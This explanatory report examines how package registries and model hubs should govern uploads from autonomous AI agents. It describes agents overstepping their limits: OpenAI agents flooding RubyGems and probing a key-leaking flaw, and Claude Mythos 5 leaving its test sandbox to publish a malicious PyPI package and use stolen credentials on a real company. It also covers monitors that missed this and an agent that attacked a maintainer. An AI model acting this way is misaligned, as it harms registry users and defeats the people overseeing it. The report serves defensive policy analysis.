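# How package registries and model hubs should handle contributions from autonomous agents

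## Registries, model hubs and repositories, and what agents submit to them

A package registry is a public service from which software tools download reusable code by name. The best known are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, does the same for trained AI models and datasets. Both depend on contributions from strangers, as do the open-source projects whose code ends up on the registries. Until recently, those contributions came from people or from simple scripts that people had set up. Some now come from autonomous agents, which are AI systems that take a chain of actions, such as writing code and submitting it, without a person approving each one. Agents open accounts, publish packages and propose changes to other people's projects, sometimes without anyone having asked for that specific action.

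### From source code to someone else's machine

A developer who writes a small JavaScript library for formatting dates keeps the source code in a repository, which stores every past version and shows who changed what. The repository is usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. It also contains a file, package.json, that lists the package's name, its version number and the other packages it needs. To release a version, the developer runs a publish command, which packs the files into an archive and uploads it to npm without anyone on npm's staff reading the code first. Many projects leave this step to a build workflow, a script that runs on a hosting company's servers when the developer marks a version as ready.

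A release archive may not match the source repository. RedMonk's *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (2026) recounts that in the attack on xz, a compression tool common on Linux systems, the harmful build instructions were in the release archives but not in the public source code. Reading the entire repository would not have revealed them.

To install a package, a developer types "npm install" and the package's name. The package manager, a program on the developer's machine, downloads that package's archive, then the packages it depends on, then the packages those depend on, although the developer chose only the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) divides what happens next into an installation phase, when the package manager unpacks the code and builds it if necessary, and a running phase, when the developer's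 program uses it.

Installing a package can be enough to run its author's code. Some packages need preparation on the user's machine, often compiling a part written in C, and package managers let the author supply a script for that. The script runs with the permissions of the person installing the package, so it can also read the access keys on the machine and send them away. Ladisa and colleagues compared seven package managers and found that five let packages run code during installation: npm, pip (Python), Composer (PHP), gem (Ruby) and Cargo (Rust). With the standard tools for Go and Java, an attacker had to wait until the user built or ran something with the package.

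Attackers have often used packages that run code at installation. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a study of malicious packages from past attacks, found that 56% of them triggered their malicious code at installation and 43% when a program ran them. The study treated Ruby as having no way to run code at installation, but Ladisa and colleagues later showed that gem's build step provides one.

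The npm part of this is now out of date. Version 12 of the npm tool, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The rival tools pnpm and Bun had already made this change, and *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes the number of packages that need such scripts as "vanishingly small". For people who have upgraded, attackers have lost their quickest way to get code to run. A package nobody has read is still dangerous, because its code runs as soon as a program loads it, and pip still runs a package's setup script when it has to build from source instead of using a prebuilt version.

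### Two kinds of gate

Almost anyone can publish to package registries and model hubs. RedMonk describes the registries as open catalogs in which anyone can publish and names go to whoever takes them first. Checks are either automated around the time of publication or done afterward. Scanners look for known patterns, security companies send in reports, and staff act on them. RedMonk reports that PyPI's staff handled two-thirds of the more than 2,000 malware reports they received in 2025 within four hours. That is quick, but users could install those packages in the meantime. A malicious Rust package, finch-rust, stayed on its registry for ten days that December.

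In a project repository, by contrast, a maintainer reviews each outside change before it enters the project. An outsider copies the code, changes the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the original. The maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reads it, asks questions, and merges or closes it. Every submission, good or bad, takes up a person's time. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 prominent projects and communities with rules on AI contributions. They found that maintainers most consistently complained of a review bottleneck, because AI reduces the effort needed to produce a pull request but not the effort needed to check it. Large companies also have to manage the volume. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week and now uses language models to help screen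 them.

An attacker can steal a project's credentials through a pull request that is never merged. Many projects run automated tests on a pull request before anyone has read it, and a careless configuration lets the submitted code run with access to those credentials. OpenSSF (2026), an industry body for open-source security, warned in March that an autonomous campaign called "hackerbot-claw" was scanning public repositories for this mistake and had already compromised several well-known projects.

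Neither repository review nor registry checks can make up for gaps in the other. A merged pull request reaches users in the project's next release, with the project's reputation behind it. If a maintainer rejects an agent's pull request, the agent can still publish the same code on a registry as a new package, without any maintainer's approval.

### Degrees of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They rank agents on five levels according to the user's role. At the first level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, they share the planning and the work. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user. At the fourth, it asks only for approval at certain risky points, and at the fifth, the user can only watch. *TrustX Agent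 Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that organisations build in-house, uses the same levels and calls for stricter governance at each higher one.

The ladder describes an agent as its user sees it. Registry staff and maintainers stand outside, and they also need to know whether anybody will answer when they write to complain. For them four degrees will do:

- A person using an AI assistant. The model suggests code, and the person decides what to keep and sends it in. This is not an autonomous agent, though the result can look identical.
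- A supervised agent. It edits files and runs tests by itself, and a person approves the steps that matter, above all the submission.
- An agent acting alone for a known operator. Nobody approves the submission, but staff or maintainers can identify the person or company that runs the agent and can stop it.
- An agent nobody admits to running. It acts alone, and the people on the receiving end cannot find out whose it is.

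An agent's autonomy is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that does arithmetic unsupervised for hours is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. On a registry, the most important tool is the publishing credential, so an agent that holds one deserves more care, even under close supervision, than an unsupervised agent without one.

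Outsiders also find it hard to establish how autonomous an agent was. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it, a blog post attacking him appeared on the agent's site. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on his blog, The Shamblog, reproduces a later statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find projects, open pull requests and answer comments on a schedule, and usually answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh had this statement, the agent's configuration file and its public record of activity, but he still gave only a 75% probability that the agent wrote the post by itself. He gave 20% to the operator having directed it and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. A maintainer who has only a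 pull request will be less able to judge, so a rule that depends on the exact degree of autonomy will mostly depend on what submitters declare.

### Who wrote it and who sent it

A contribution can be agent-authored, agent-submitted, both or neither, and real examples exist of each combination.

As far as anyone knows, no agent wrote or submitted the xz backdoor. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent years earning maintainer status through legitimate work, then built and signed the backdoored releases himself. In another case, a known, trusted member of the committee that steers Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside browsers, submitted a 19,000-line pull request that he had generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Yang and colleagues report that over 80 developers responded by petitioning for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. On registries, build workflows routinely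 upload code that people wrote. Such a workflow is usually a plain script with no AI in it, but an agent could do the same job, and its uploads would look much the same to the registry because both come from a machine with a valid credential. MJ Rathbun's pull request was both written and submitted by an agent.

Rules tend to address either who wrote a contribution or who submitted it, but not both. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines any contribution that its maintainers believe derives from AI output. This covers the Node.js case, whether or not the sender is trusted, but not an agent that uploads human-written code. JabRef, a reference manager, tells agents not to automate the submission of code changes. Taken alone, that clause would allow an agent's work if a person pasted it in by hand, though JabRef has a separate clause against agents writing whole pull requests. PC Gamer's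 *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Matplotlib's volunteers receive both AI output that people have copied across and requests from agents acting alone.

*Ruby Coding Agents*, an index of GitHub activity, found traces of agents in 8,666 pull requests in public Ruby repositories in May 2026, or 5.6% of the total. Some agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody can say by how much.

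### Four cases a rule must handle

The easiest agent submissions to overlook are useful ones from accountable operators, such as a fix for a real bug that passes the tests and that somebody takes responsibility for. A measure that blocks all agent submissions would block these too. Of the 67 projects that Yang and colleagues studied, 40 mainly allow AI-assisted work under conditions such as disclosure and a human who answers for it. They selected projects that already had AI rules, so the count can't be generalized to open source at large.

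Agents can submit low-quality work in bulk without anyone intending harm. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described some AI-assisted submissions as neat, well formatted and incapable of doing what they claimed. One such submission takes a reviewer an hour, and hundreds can take up all of a project's time. FastAPI's maintainers compare low-effort AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack on human effort. Bulk submissions take less of reviewers' time on a registry, where no one reads each upload, but they fill search results, use up names and hide the packages that staff should be looking at.

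In the third case, an attacker controls the agent. The attacker may run the agent, as in the hackerbot-claw campaign, or may hijack someone else's by planting instructions in text the agent will read, such as a bug report or a package description. Hijacking is harder to address with account rules because the operator is honest and the account may have a clean record.

Finally, an agent can do harm that its operator did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a 2026 security exercise, having concluded that the registry was part of the simulation. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's agents more than 2,000 packages submitted to RubyGems in May 2026. OpenAI says the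 tasks it had set were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026).

To a registry, this last case can look just like an attack. A member of the RubyGems security team called the May flood a "major malicious attack", which was a fair description of what the team could see. Staff have to base their first response on what the package does. Intent matters later, when they decide whom to contact and whether to reinstate an account.

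### What each party can see and control

Registry staff can see accounts, email addresses, upload times and the uploaded files. They can refuse sign-ups, hold a release, quarantine a package (block its installation while they investigate) or delete it. They can't see the instructions behind an upload, and often can't see who is responsible for it. PyPI's automated systems removed the Claude model's package after about an hour, and Anthropic later told PyPI where it had come from.

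A maintainer sees the proposed change, the conversation around it and the submitter's public history. Maintainers have almost complete control within their own project. They can merge or close a pull request, block an account, and decide which tests run on a stranger's code. They don't have that control outside the project. Shambaugh could close the agent's pull request, but he could only ask its operator to switch the agent off.

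Only the agent's operator has the instructions, the logs and the off switch, but the operator may not read the logs. Anthropic discovered the PyPI episode in July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's own models. By then the package had long since run on 15 real systems. The anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case followed the agent mainly through its blog and switched between several companies' models, so no single provider saw all of the agent's activity. An operator may also know about an incident and not disclose it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary on the report by Kitts and colleagues, notes their finding that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its part in the attack. He argues that, if this is right, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it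 and chose not to say so, and he thinks both are bad.

The user, meaning whoever installs the package, sees the least: a name, a version, a date, a download count and perhaps a signed statement of where the file came from. But users do control their own machines. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains how they can list the packages that have install scripts, approve some, deny the rest and save those choices with the project. They can also set a cooldown, which blocks releases newer than a given age. Many users are automated systems that fetch the newest version of every package. When attackers compromised the Python package LiteLLM, the malicious release was downloaded more than 119,000 times in the few hours it was available, which RedMonk attributes to such systems.

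No party has both the knowledge and the power to deal with all four cases, and the available measures divide up accordingly.

| Measure | Main case | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules that name an operator | Useful work; unintended harm | Gives staff someone who can stop the agent |
| Trusted publishing and provenance attestation | Attacker in control | Replaces stored passwords and ties a file to its source and build |
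| Publishing limits | Bulk; unintended harm | Caps what one account can upload |
| Staged publishing | Hijacked agent; unintended harm | Makes a person approve a release before anyone can install it |
| Scanning and cooldowns | Attacker in control; unintended harm | Allows time to detect a bad release |
| Screening on model hubs | Attacker in control | Checks models, datasets and agent skills for harmful content |
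| Project policy on agents | Useful work; bulk | Sets the conditions for contributing |
| Review-queue rules and vouching | Bulk | Rations maintainers' attention |
| Quarantine, removal and notices | Attacker in control; unintended harm | Stops further installs and warns people who already have the package |

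## What agents did on RubyGems and PyPI in 2026

The flood of packages on RubyGems and the malicious package on PyPI both came from agents whose operators meant no harm. Few people seem to have installed anything from the flood, but a security company lost credentials to the PyPI package.

### The flood on RubyGems

RubyGems already routinely removed malicious gems, as Ruby packages are called. In *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025), RubyGems staff wrote that their own systems detected 70–80% of the gems they removed. That figure can't include malicious gems that nobody noticed. Kitts and colleagues date the first agent package to 5 May 2026 and the first with "oai" in its name to 8 May, but the first public warning came on 12 May. Nothing delayed uploads from new accounts, so only an automated scanner could have stopped these early packages.

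The 2,000 packages arrived on 11 and 12 May, after two safeguards had failed. RubyGems requires new users to confirm an email address, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed this step to create a large number of accounts. The limit on how fast anyone could create accounts was also too loose. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that sign-ups would probably stay closed until RubyGems had tightened that limit and turned on a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach the site.

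Staff closed sign-ups altogether on 12 May. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, an account from Mend.io, a security company that helps protect the registry, describes this as the only practical option left. IsDown (2026), an outage tracker, copied the registry's status notices. The first cited a DDoS attack, which floods a site with traffic from many machines. Another, early on 13 May, said that the spam had stopped and that staff had blocked the accounts responsible and yanked more than 500 packages, withdrawing them so that package managers would no longer install them. Sign-ups reopened on 16 May.

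The closure had little effect on established users. Adlam notes in *RubyGems May Attack* that they could still install gems and publish their own. RubyGems does not let anyone replace a published version, and this safeguard held throughout, so the agents could add junk but could not alter the releases that people relied on.

Reopening let some of the agents' packages back in. Kitts and colleagues found five more from 26 and 27 May and another 83 from 18 June. These batches may have been so much smaller because of the tighter limits, but OpenAI may also have been running fewer agents on this kind of task. The packages don't show which explanation is right. Agents were still publishing almost five weeks after staff had marked the incident as resolved.

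### What the packages were for

RubyDoc.info, a separate site, generates reference pages for gems. According to Adlam, the agents published gems containing a script, and RubyDoc.info ran it while building their reference pages. The script collected public pages from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth. The results then went onto RubyGems inside another gem, where anyone could download them.

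RubyDoc.info ran the code in a container as a safeguard, to separate it from the rest of the server. Adlam, drawing on a review by the Ruby core developer Aaron Patterson, explains that the container had network access, so a script inside it could still fetch websites. RubyDoc.info had not restricted the container's outgoing connections. RubyGems' own rules had little effect on this step because a gem's code could run without anyone installing it.

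Kitts and colleagues also report that agents tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, which are automatic notifications that the registry sends to other sites. They report that agents used Ruby packages to exploit Artifactory, the software in which OpenAI kept packages for internal use. Private registries therefore have the same problem as public ones, and a company's own agents may be the source.

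### Why nobody could find a motive in May

Security companies could read the packages within a day or two, but not the instructions behind them. Maciej Mensfeld, a product manager at Mend.io who works on RubyGems security, gave the first public description. The Hacker News (2026) quoted him as saying the packages were "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits". Outlets disagreed about who "us" was. SecurityWeek took it to mean RubyGems itself. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* named Mend.io, while Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported an attack on the registry's engineers and staff.

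The contents of the gems were just as confusing. A criminal who publishes a malicious package normally wants people to install it and hopes to steal something valuable. Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, studied more than 150 gems that became known as GemStuffer. It found that many had few or no downloads, and that they did not appear designed to compromise developers on a large scale, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). The scraped data consisted of council calendars and committee agendas.

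Socket offered four possible explanations: registry spam, a trial version of a worm, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how far someone could abuse a registry. The scraper explanation was the closest to the truth. Mend.io had also found empty gems, and suggested that somebody was either preparing a later attack or trying to overwhelm reviewers with noise.

An agent with a web-lookup task and no ordinary route to the web fits these facts better. It would go to this trouble for public data because it needed the page to finish its task. But even this explanation is partly inference. Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and from conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and don't know why the agents chose this strategy. The code could also mislead readers. Willison points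 to a comment in which an agent labelled its own script a "malicious crawler/exfil" (short for exfiltration, or smuggling data out), so anyone who read it in May had good reason to assume a human attacker.

### Reconciling the counts

Published totals run from just over a hundred packages to tens of thousands. Much of the spread comes from counting different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
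|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Mensfeld, in an early update | Packages removed so far |
| More than 150 | Socket | Gems in the GemStuffer group |
| More than 500 | RubyGems, 13 May | Packages yanked |
| More than 2,000 | Kitts and colleagues | Packages submitted on 11–12 May |
| "Tens of thousands" | Mend.io | Packages uploaded |

The removal figures are successive counts of the same clean-up, and staff may have removed more packages after 13 May. The gap between 2,000 and tens of thousands is harder to explain, because both figures describe uploads. Mend.io may have counted every new version of the same gem, since Socket saw the scripts raise version numbers and publish again. It may also have included uploads that RubyGems rejected. Mend.io was writing during the clean-up, while sign-ups were still closed. The figure of 2,000 is safer because it comes from a later study of packages that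 other people can also inspect, though none of these numbers measures harm to users.

### How researchers traced the packages to OpenAI

OpenAI's part in the incident became public on 11 September, four months after the flood. Kitts and colleagues had several kinds of evidence, some of it weak. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, rated the packages they tested as 100% AI-generated, which suggests that a language model wrote them but doesn't show which company's. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". Someone could have added these labels to implicate OpenAI, although hundreds of meaningless package names would be a strange way to do that.

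In a second incident, also in May, agents took over a German wiki called DseWiki and used it to ask for answers and pool results during a timed web-lookup task. OpenAI has confirmed that these agents were its own, and Willison finds their resemblance to the agents in the first incident the most convincing part of the case.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the agents behind the June packages had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. It also reports that 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a web page retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily. The shared files are strong evidence of a link to the wiki agents, but only for the June packages. The May agents were after different files, mostly UK local government pages. The link between the main flood and the wiki therefore depends on similar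 material and the same retrieval methods, and plenty of other people's software could use r.jina.ai.

OpenAI then confirmed whose agents they were and roughly what they were doing. In a statement reproduced in Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, it said its agents used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement leaves out the bulk accounts, the code that ran on RubyDoc.info and the attempts to steal keys.

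According to Adlam, RubyGems says it cannot establish from its own evidence that OpenAI was responsible. That evidence consisted of throwaway accounts and the uploaded files. To identify the operator, outsiders had to recognise habits they had seen on another site, and the operator then had to confirm their identification.

### The attempt on users' keys

Some of the packages contained code that looked for other people's API keys, which let a program act for an account, for instance to publish a new version. Muncaster dates the attempt to 12 May and reports that it targeted a flaw RubyGems did not yet know about.

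RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), published in July, explains the flaw. To save time, the network that delivers the site's pages kept copies of recent responses. When someone signed in with an old version of the gem tool, the network could keep the response containing that person's key for up to an hour and give it to the next person who signed in. RubyGems assumes the flaw had existed for most of the past nine years. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security reported it on 6 July, and staff fixed it on 9 July and revoked every key of the affected type on 23 July. The agents had tried to exploit it about eight weeks before the fix.

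Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, found no evidence that the agents obtained any keys, Adlam reports. Patterson's review explains why the packages don't show whether they did. The code searched for somebody else's key and, if it found none, used one already written into the package, so a successful upload afterwards doesn't prove theft. RubyGems' records might not reveal a theft either. The July advisory acknowledges that the logs covered only a recent period and that the system recorded everything done with a key under its rightful owner's name. The system also had no alert for a key used from an unfamiliar address. Ruby Central's finding therefore makes a successful theft less likely but doesn't rule it out.

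A thief with a stolen API key could not have changed any existing release. If the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication for API requests, the thief also could not have published anything or changed a gem's owners with the key alone. But RubyGems did not require that setting for everyone. On an account without it, a thief could have released a higher-numbered version of a popular gem, and package managers would have installed it by default.

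RubyGems also missed a warning. The packages its staff removed in May included attempts to exploit this flaw, but Colby Swandale, the registry's technical lead, writes that his team learned of it only because someone told them. Nobody has time to read hundreds of junk packages during a flood, but spending a few hours on a sample afterwards might have exposed the flaw in May.

### One package on PyPI

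The PyPI incident began with a security test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise. The model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

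In a later alignment assessment, a study of whether its models had behaved as intended, Anthropic numbered the 1,881 actions in the run. The main stages were these:

| Actions | What the model did | Registry safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet | None applied; containment was the job of Anthropic and Irregular |
| 60–69 | Chose to publish a malicious package under a name that the fictional company's staff would install | Missing: the name was free, and anyone could take it |
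| 85–300 | Tried many email providers so that it could open a PyPI account | Held: sign-up checks kept it out |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register an email address, and briefly for money to pay for one | Held |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed | Gave way: PyPI had not blocked the email provider it found. Missing: a hold before release |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company | Automated removal worked, but too late for this company |
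| 1685–1881 | Worked on another malicious package until the session timed out | Not put to the test |

PyPI's sign-up checks slowed the model down. It first tried to get an email address around action 85 and published only around action 1395, a gap of about 70% of the run. It tried credentials for payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency before it found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI accepted. A person might have given up much sooner. The runs in Anthropic's group of incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an agent to try every provider it can find.

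The model published three versions of its package. The package was available for "roughly one hour" according to Anthropic's first account, and PyPI removed it within an hour according to the second. The model kept working after the removal and was preparing another package when its session ran out. PyPI had no way of reaching whoever was running it.

In July, Anthropic described the 15 systems that ran the package as real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, in which case no ordinary developer ran the code. Registries rely on these vendors to install new packages in isolated environments and see what they do. But one vendor's scanner held working credentials, which the package sent to the model, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

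### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The model had false information about its surroundings. Early on, it noted in its written reasoning that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the possibility that this was the real PyPI, partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates and partly because it took a 2026 date as a sign that the setting was staged. Anthropic already thought that the lengths the model had gone to "fall short of ideal behavior".

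The later assessment is more critical. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote. It identifies two faults: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, or a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Several experiments support the change. Researchers showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real, but during the run the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package and added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its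 target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, as often as before.

A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet had more effect. When the researchers inserted it, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

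Registries might be able to use this finding by adding a plain notice to their replies to sign-up and upload requests, stating that this is the public registry and that real people install from it. An agent would see the notice in the output of one of its tools, which is where the researchers placed the line about the live host. The notice could make an agent like Mythos 5 stop, and would probably work better than terms of use that the agent accepted hours earlier. However, this is an extrapolation from tests on one model, and an attacker could tell an agent to ignore the notice.

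Newer models behave better, but not well enough for a registry to rely on them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems. It also found no single cause in Mythos 5's training for the biased reasoning.

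An operator also cannot count on catching such behaviour by reading the model's reasoning afterwards. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, and AI graders did much of the classifying. Anthropic has published the transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

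The two explanations are compatible, because isolation from the internet would have kept the model away from PyPI, and better judgement would have made it stop once it got there. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

### Why one control would not have covered both

The RubyGems incident involved far more packages than the PyPI one. RubyGems had no sign-up page for four days, and its staff had to clean up hundreds of gems. PyPI dealt with its single package in an hour, but that package led to a break-in at a real company. Staff who prioritize investigations by volume would have left the PyPI case, which did more harm, until last.

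A limit on uploads would have reduced the RubyGems flood if the agents could not get around it by opening new accounts. It would not have stopped the PyPI package, because three versions in quick succession look like a maintainer correcting a mistake. Malware scanning suited the PyPI case better. Some of the RubyGems packages were empty and many of the others fetched public web pages, so a scanner looking for threats to people who install packages had less to find.

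Holding new releases for a day would have kept the PyPI package away from ordinary users. It might not have protected the company whose credentials were stolen, because security vendors would want to scan packages during the hold. That company needed a scanner that held no credentials or other sensitive data. On RubyGems, a hold would have helped only if it also kept the gems from RubyDoc.info.

Both registries shared a weakness in relying on email addresses to screen new accounts, a check that agents satisfied or bypassed. Stricter email rules would have slowed the agents further, but an address from a disposable provider still gives staff nobody to contact when they need an agent switched off.

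## Deciding who may hold an account and who answers for an agent

A registry account proves that whoever opened it controlled an email address at the time. On several registries, it also proves that the holder has a second login factor besides a password, such as a code from an app. It rarely proves that the holder is a person or establishes who that person is.

### What sign-up checks stop

PyPI requires a verified email address to register a project or upload a file. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, this lets staff reach maintainers and makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

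The check's effectiveness depends on the email provider. In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed only one lenient provider, because PyPI itself asked only for a working address. PyPI does block some providers. According to Feedbagel's *PyPI Takes Action Against Spam Campaign by Prohibiting inbox.ru Email Registrations*, it barred new sign-ups from inbox.ru after a spam campaign had opened more than 250 accounts and created more than 1,500 projects. Such a block also turns away honest newcomers who use that provider, and it only slows an agent that can spend hours looking for another.

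Rules on second factors vary widely. In August 2026 they stood as follows:

| Registry | What a publisher signs in with | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | PyPI account | Compulsory for everyone since January 2024 |
| NuGet (.NET) | Microsoft account | Compulsory for everyone since 2022 |
| npm (JavaScript) | npm account | Needed to publish, unless the publisher has a token that bypasses it |
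| RubyGems (Ruby) | RubyGems account | Compulsory for owners of gems with more than 180 million downloads |
| crates.io (Rust) | GitHub account | Only if the GitHub account has one |
| Maven Central (Java) | Its own account, GitHub or Google | None on its own accounts |
| CRAN (R) | No account; a web form and a confirmation email | None, but a person reviews every package |

None of these second factors keeps an agent out. The usual one is a six-digit code, which an app calculates from the current time and a secret the site provides at set-up. The site checks the code by doing the same calculation. Any program that has the secret can produce the code in a few lines. PyPI already required a second factor from everyone, so Mythos 5 must have set one up, and Anthropic's July write-up doesn't mention it as an obstacle. A security key, which signs a message from the site, doesn't prove that the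 user is a person either, because software can imitate one unless the registry accepts only approved hardware.

Second factors do protect existing accounts, which matters because an agent that can't open an account may try to take one over. But codes can be phished. PyPI (2025) describes attackers who set up a server that passed visitors' requests on to the real site. They got into accounts, created two API tokens and uploaded two malicious releases of the num2words package. Such a server can relay a six-digit code before it expires, but a security key prevents this because its signature is valid only for the real site's address.

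Registries have blocked some other ways of taking over accounts. PyPI now checks for expired email domains, because anyone who buys one can reset the passwords of accounts registered with it. RubyGems compares passwords with a database of known leaks at sign-up, login and password reset, and has found 1,166 accounts with compromised passwords. But someone who steals a publishing token doesn't need to log in. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed through a compromised dependency. LiteLLM's maintainers would have passed any identity check, because the account was theirs.

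### Machine accounts under current terms

Under GitHub's terms that took effect in April 2026, only a human may create an account. That person may also set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. They accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and are responsible for what it does, even if other people direct it. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to their own.

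PyPI's *Terms of Service* has the same rule about humans but is stricter about machine accounts, which PyPI may allow only if they are older than the features that now do the same job, such as upload tokens, introduced in 2019. A new agent therefore has to publish through an account that belongs to a person or an organisation. Staff know which account to hold responsible, but they can't easily tell the agent's uploads from its owner's.

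GitHub keeps the agent's record separate, but its terms don't require the record to show the owner's name. On both services, a real name is optional unless someone signs up on behalf of a company or pays. Even if the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent in the Matplotlib dispute, had followed GitHub's terms, Shambaugh might still not have known whom to contact.

PyPI's terms already prohibited the account that Mythos 5 opened. This gave staff grounds to close the account but did not stop the model from opening it.

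### No distinction, or a declared bot

A registry can treat agents and people alike and judge only what they upload. Staff then don't have to guess who is behind an account, and an agent gains nothing by posing as a human. Both 2026 incidents happened where this was the practice, whatever the terms required, and staff had no operator to contact.

Self-declared bot accounts are the next step up. The person or agent signing up ticks a box, and the registry labels the account. Users can then filter out agents' packages, and staff can see whether a sudden rise in uploads comes from declared bots.

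Some of the agents on RubyGems might have ticked such a box, since an agent that puts "oai" in a package's name is probably not trying to hide. A label alone would not have stopped the flood, but a field for the agent's operator might have led staff to OpenAI in May. The PyPI package would have been just as harmful with a label, because automated scanners installed it regardless of who published it.

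If declaring an agent brings lower limits and more suspicion, operators have a reason not to do it, and the registry ends up restricting only honest operators. Declaring an agent therefore has to bring some benefit, such as a higher upload allowance or a warning before suspension.

### An owner for every agent account

A stricter registry would let an agent have an account only under a person's or organisation's existing account. The owner creates the agent's account, receives notices about it and can suspend it. If staff can't reach the owner, they can suspend the owner's account, which also suspends every agent under it. The registry knows who the owner is but need not publish the name.

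This model suits a company that intends its agent to publish. If the agent starts uploading junk, staff can stop it without disabling the company's other releases, and someone at the company will get a message about it. GitHub's machine accounts are already close to this model. The main additions would be a visible link to the owner, or at least a way to message the owner, and the power to suspend owner and agent together.

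An ownership rule would probably have changed little in the two incidents. OpenAI did not set out to publish packages on RubyGems, and Anthropic believed its model had no internet access, so neither company had any reason to register an agent. Their agents would still have signed up as ordinary users. The rule is useful for agents that someone has deliberately sent to a registry. To cover agents that end up there unintentionally, the registry must also be able to keep agents out of ordinary accounts, which current sign-up checks can't do.

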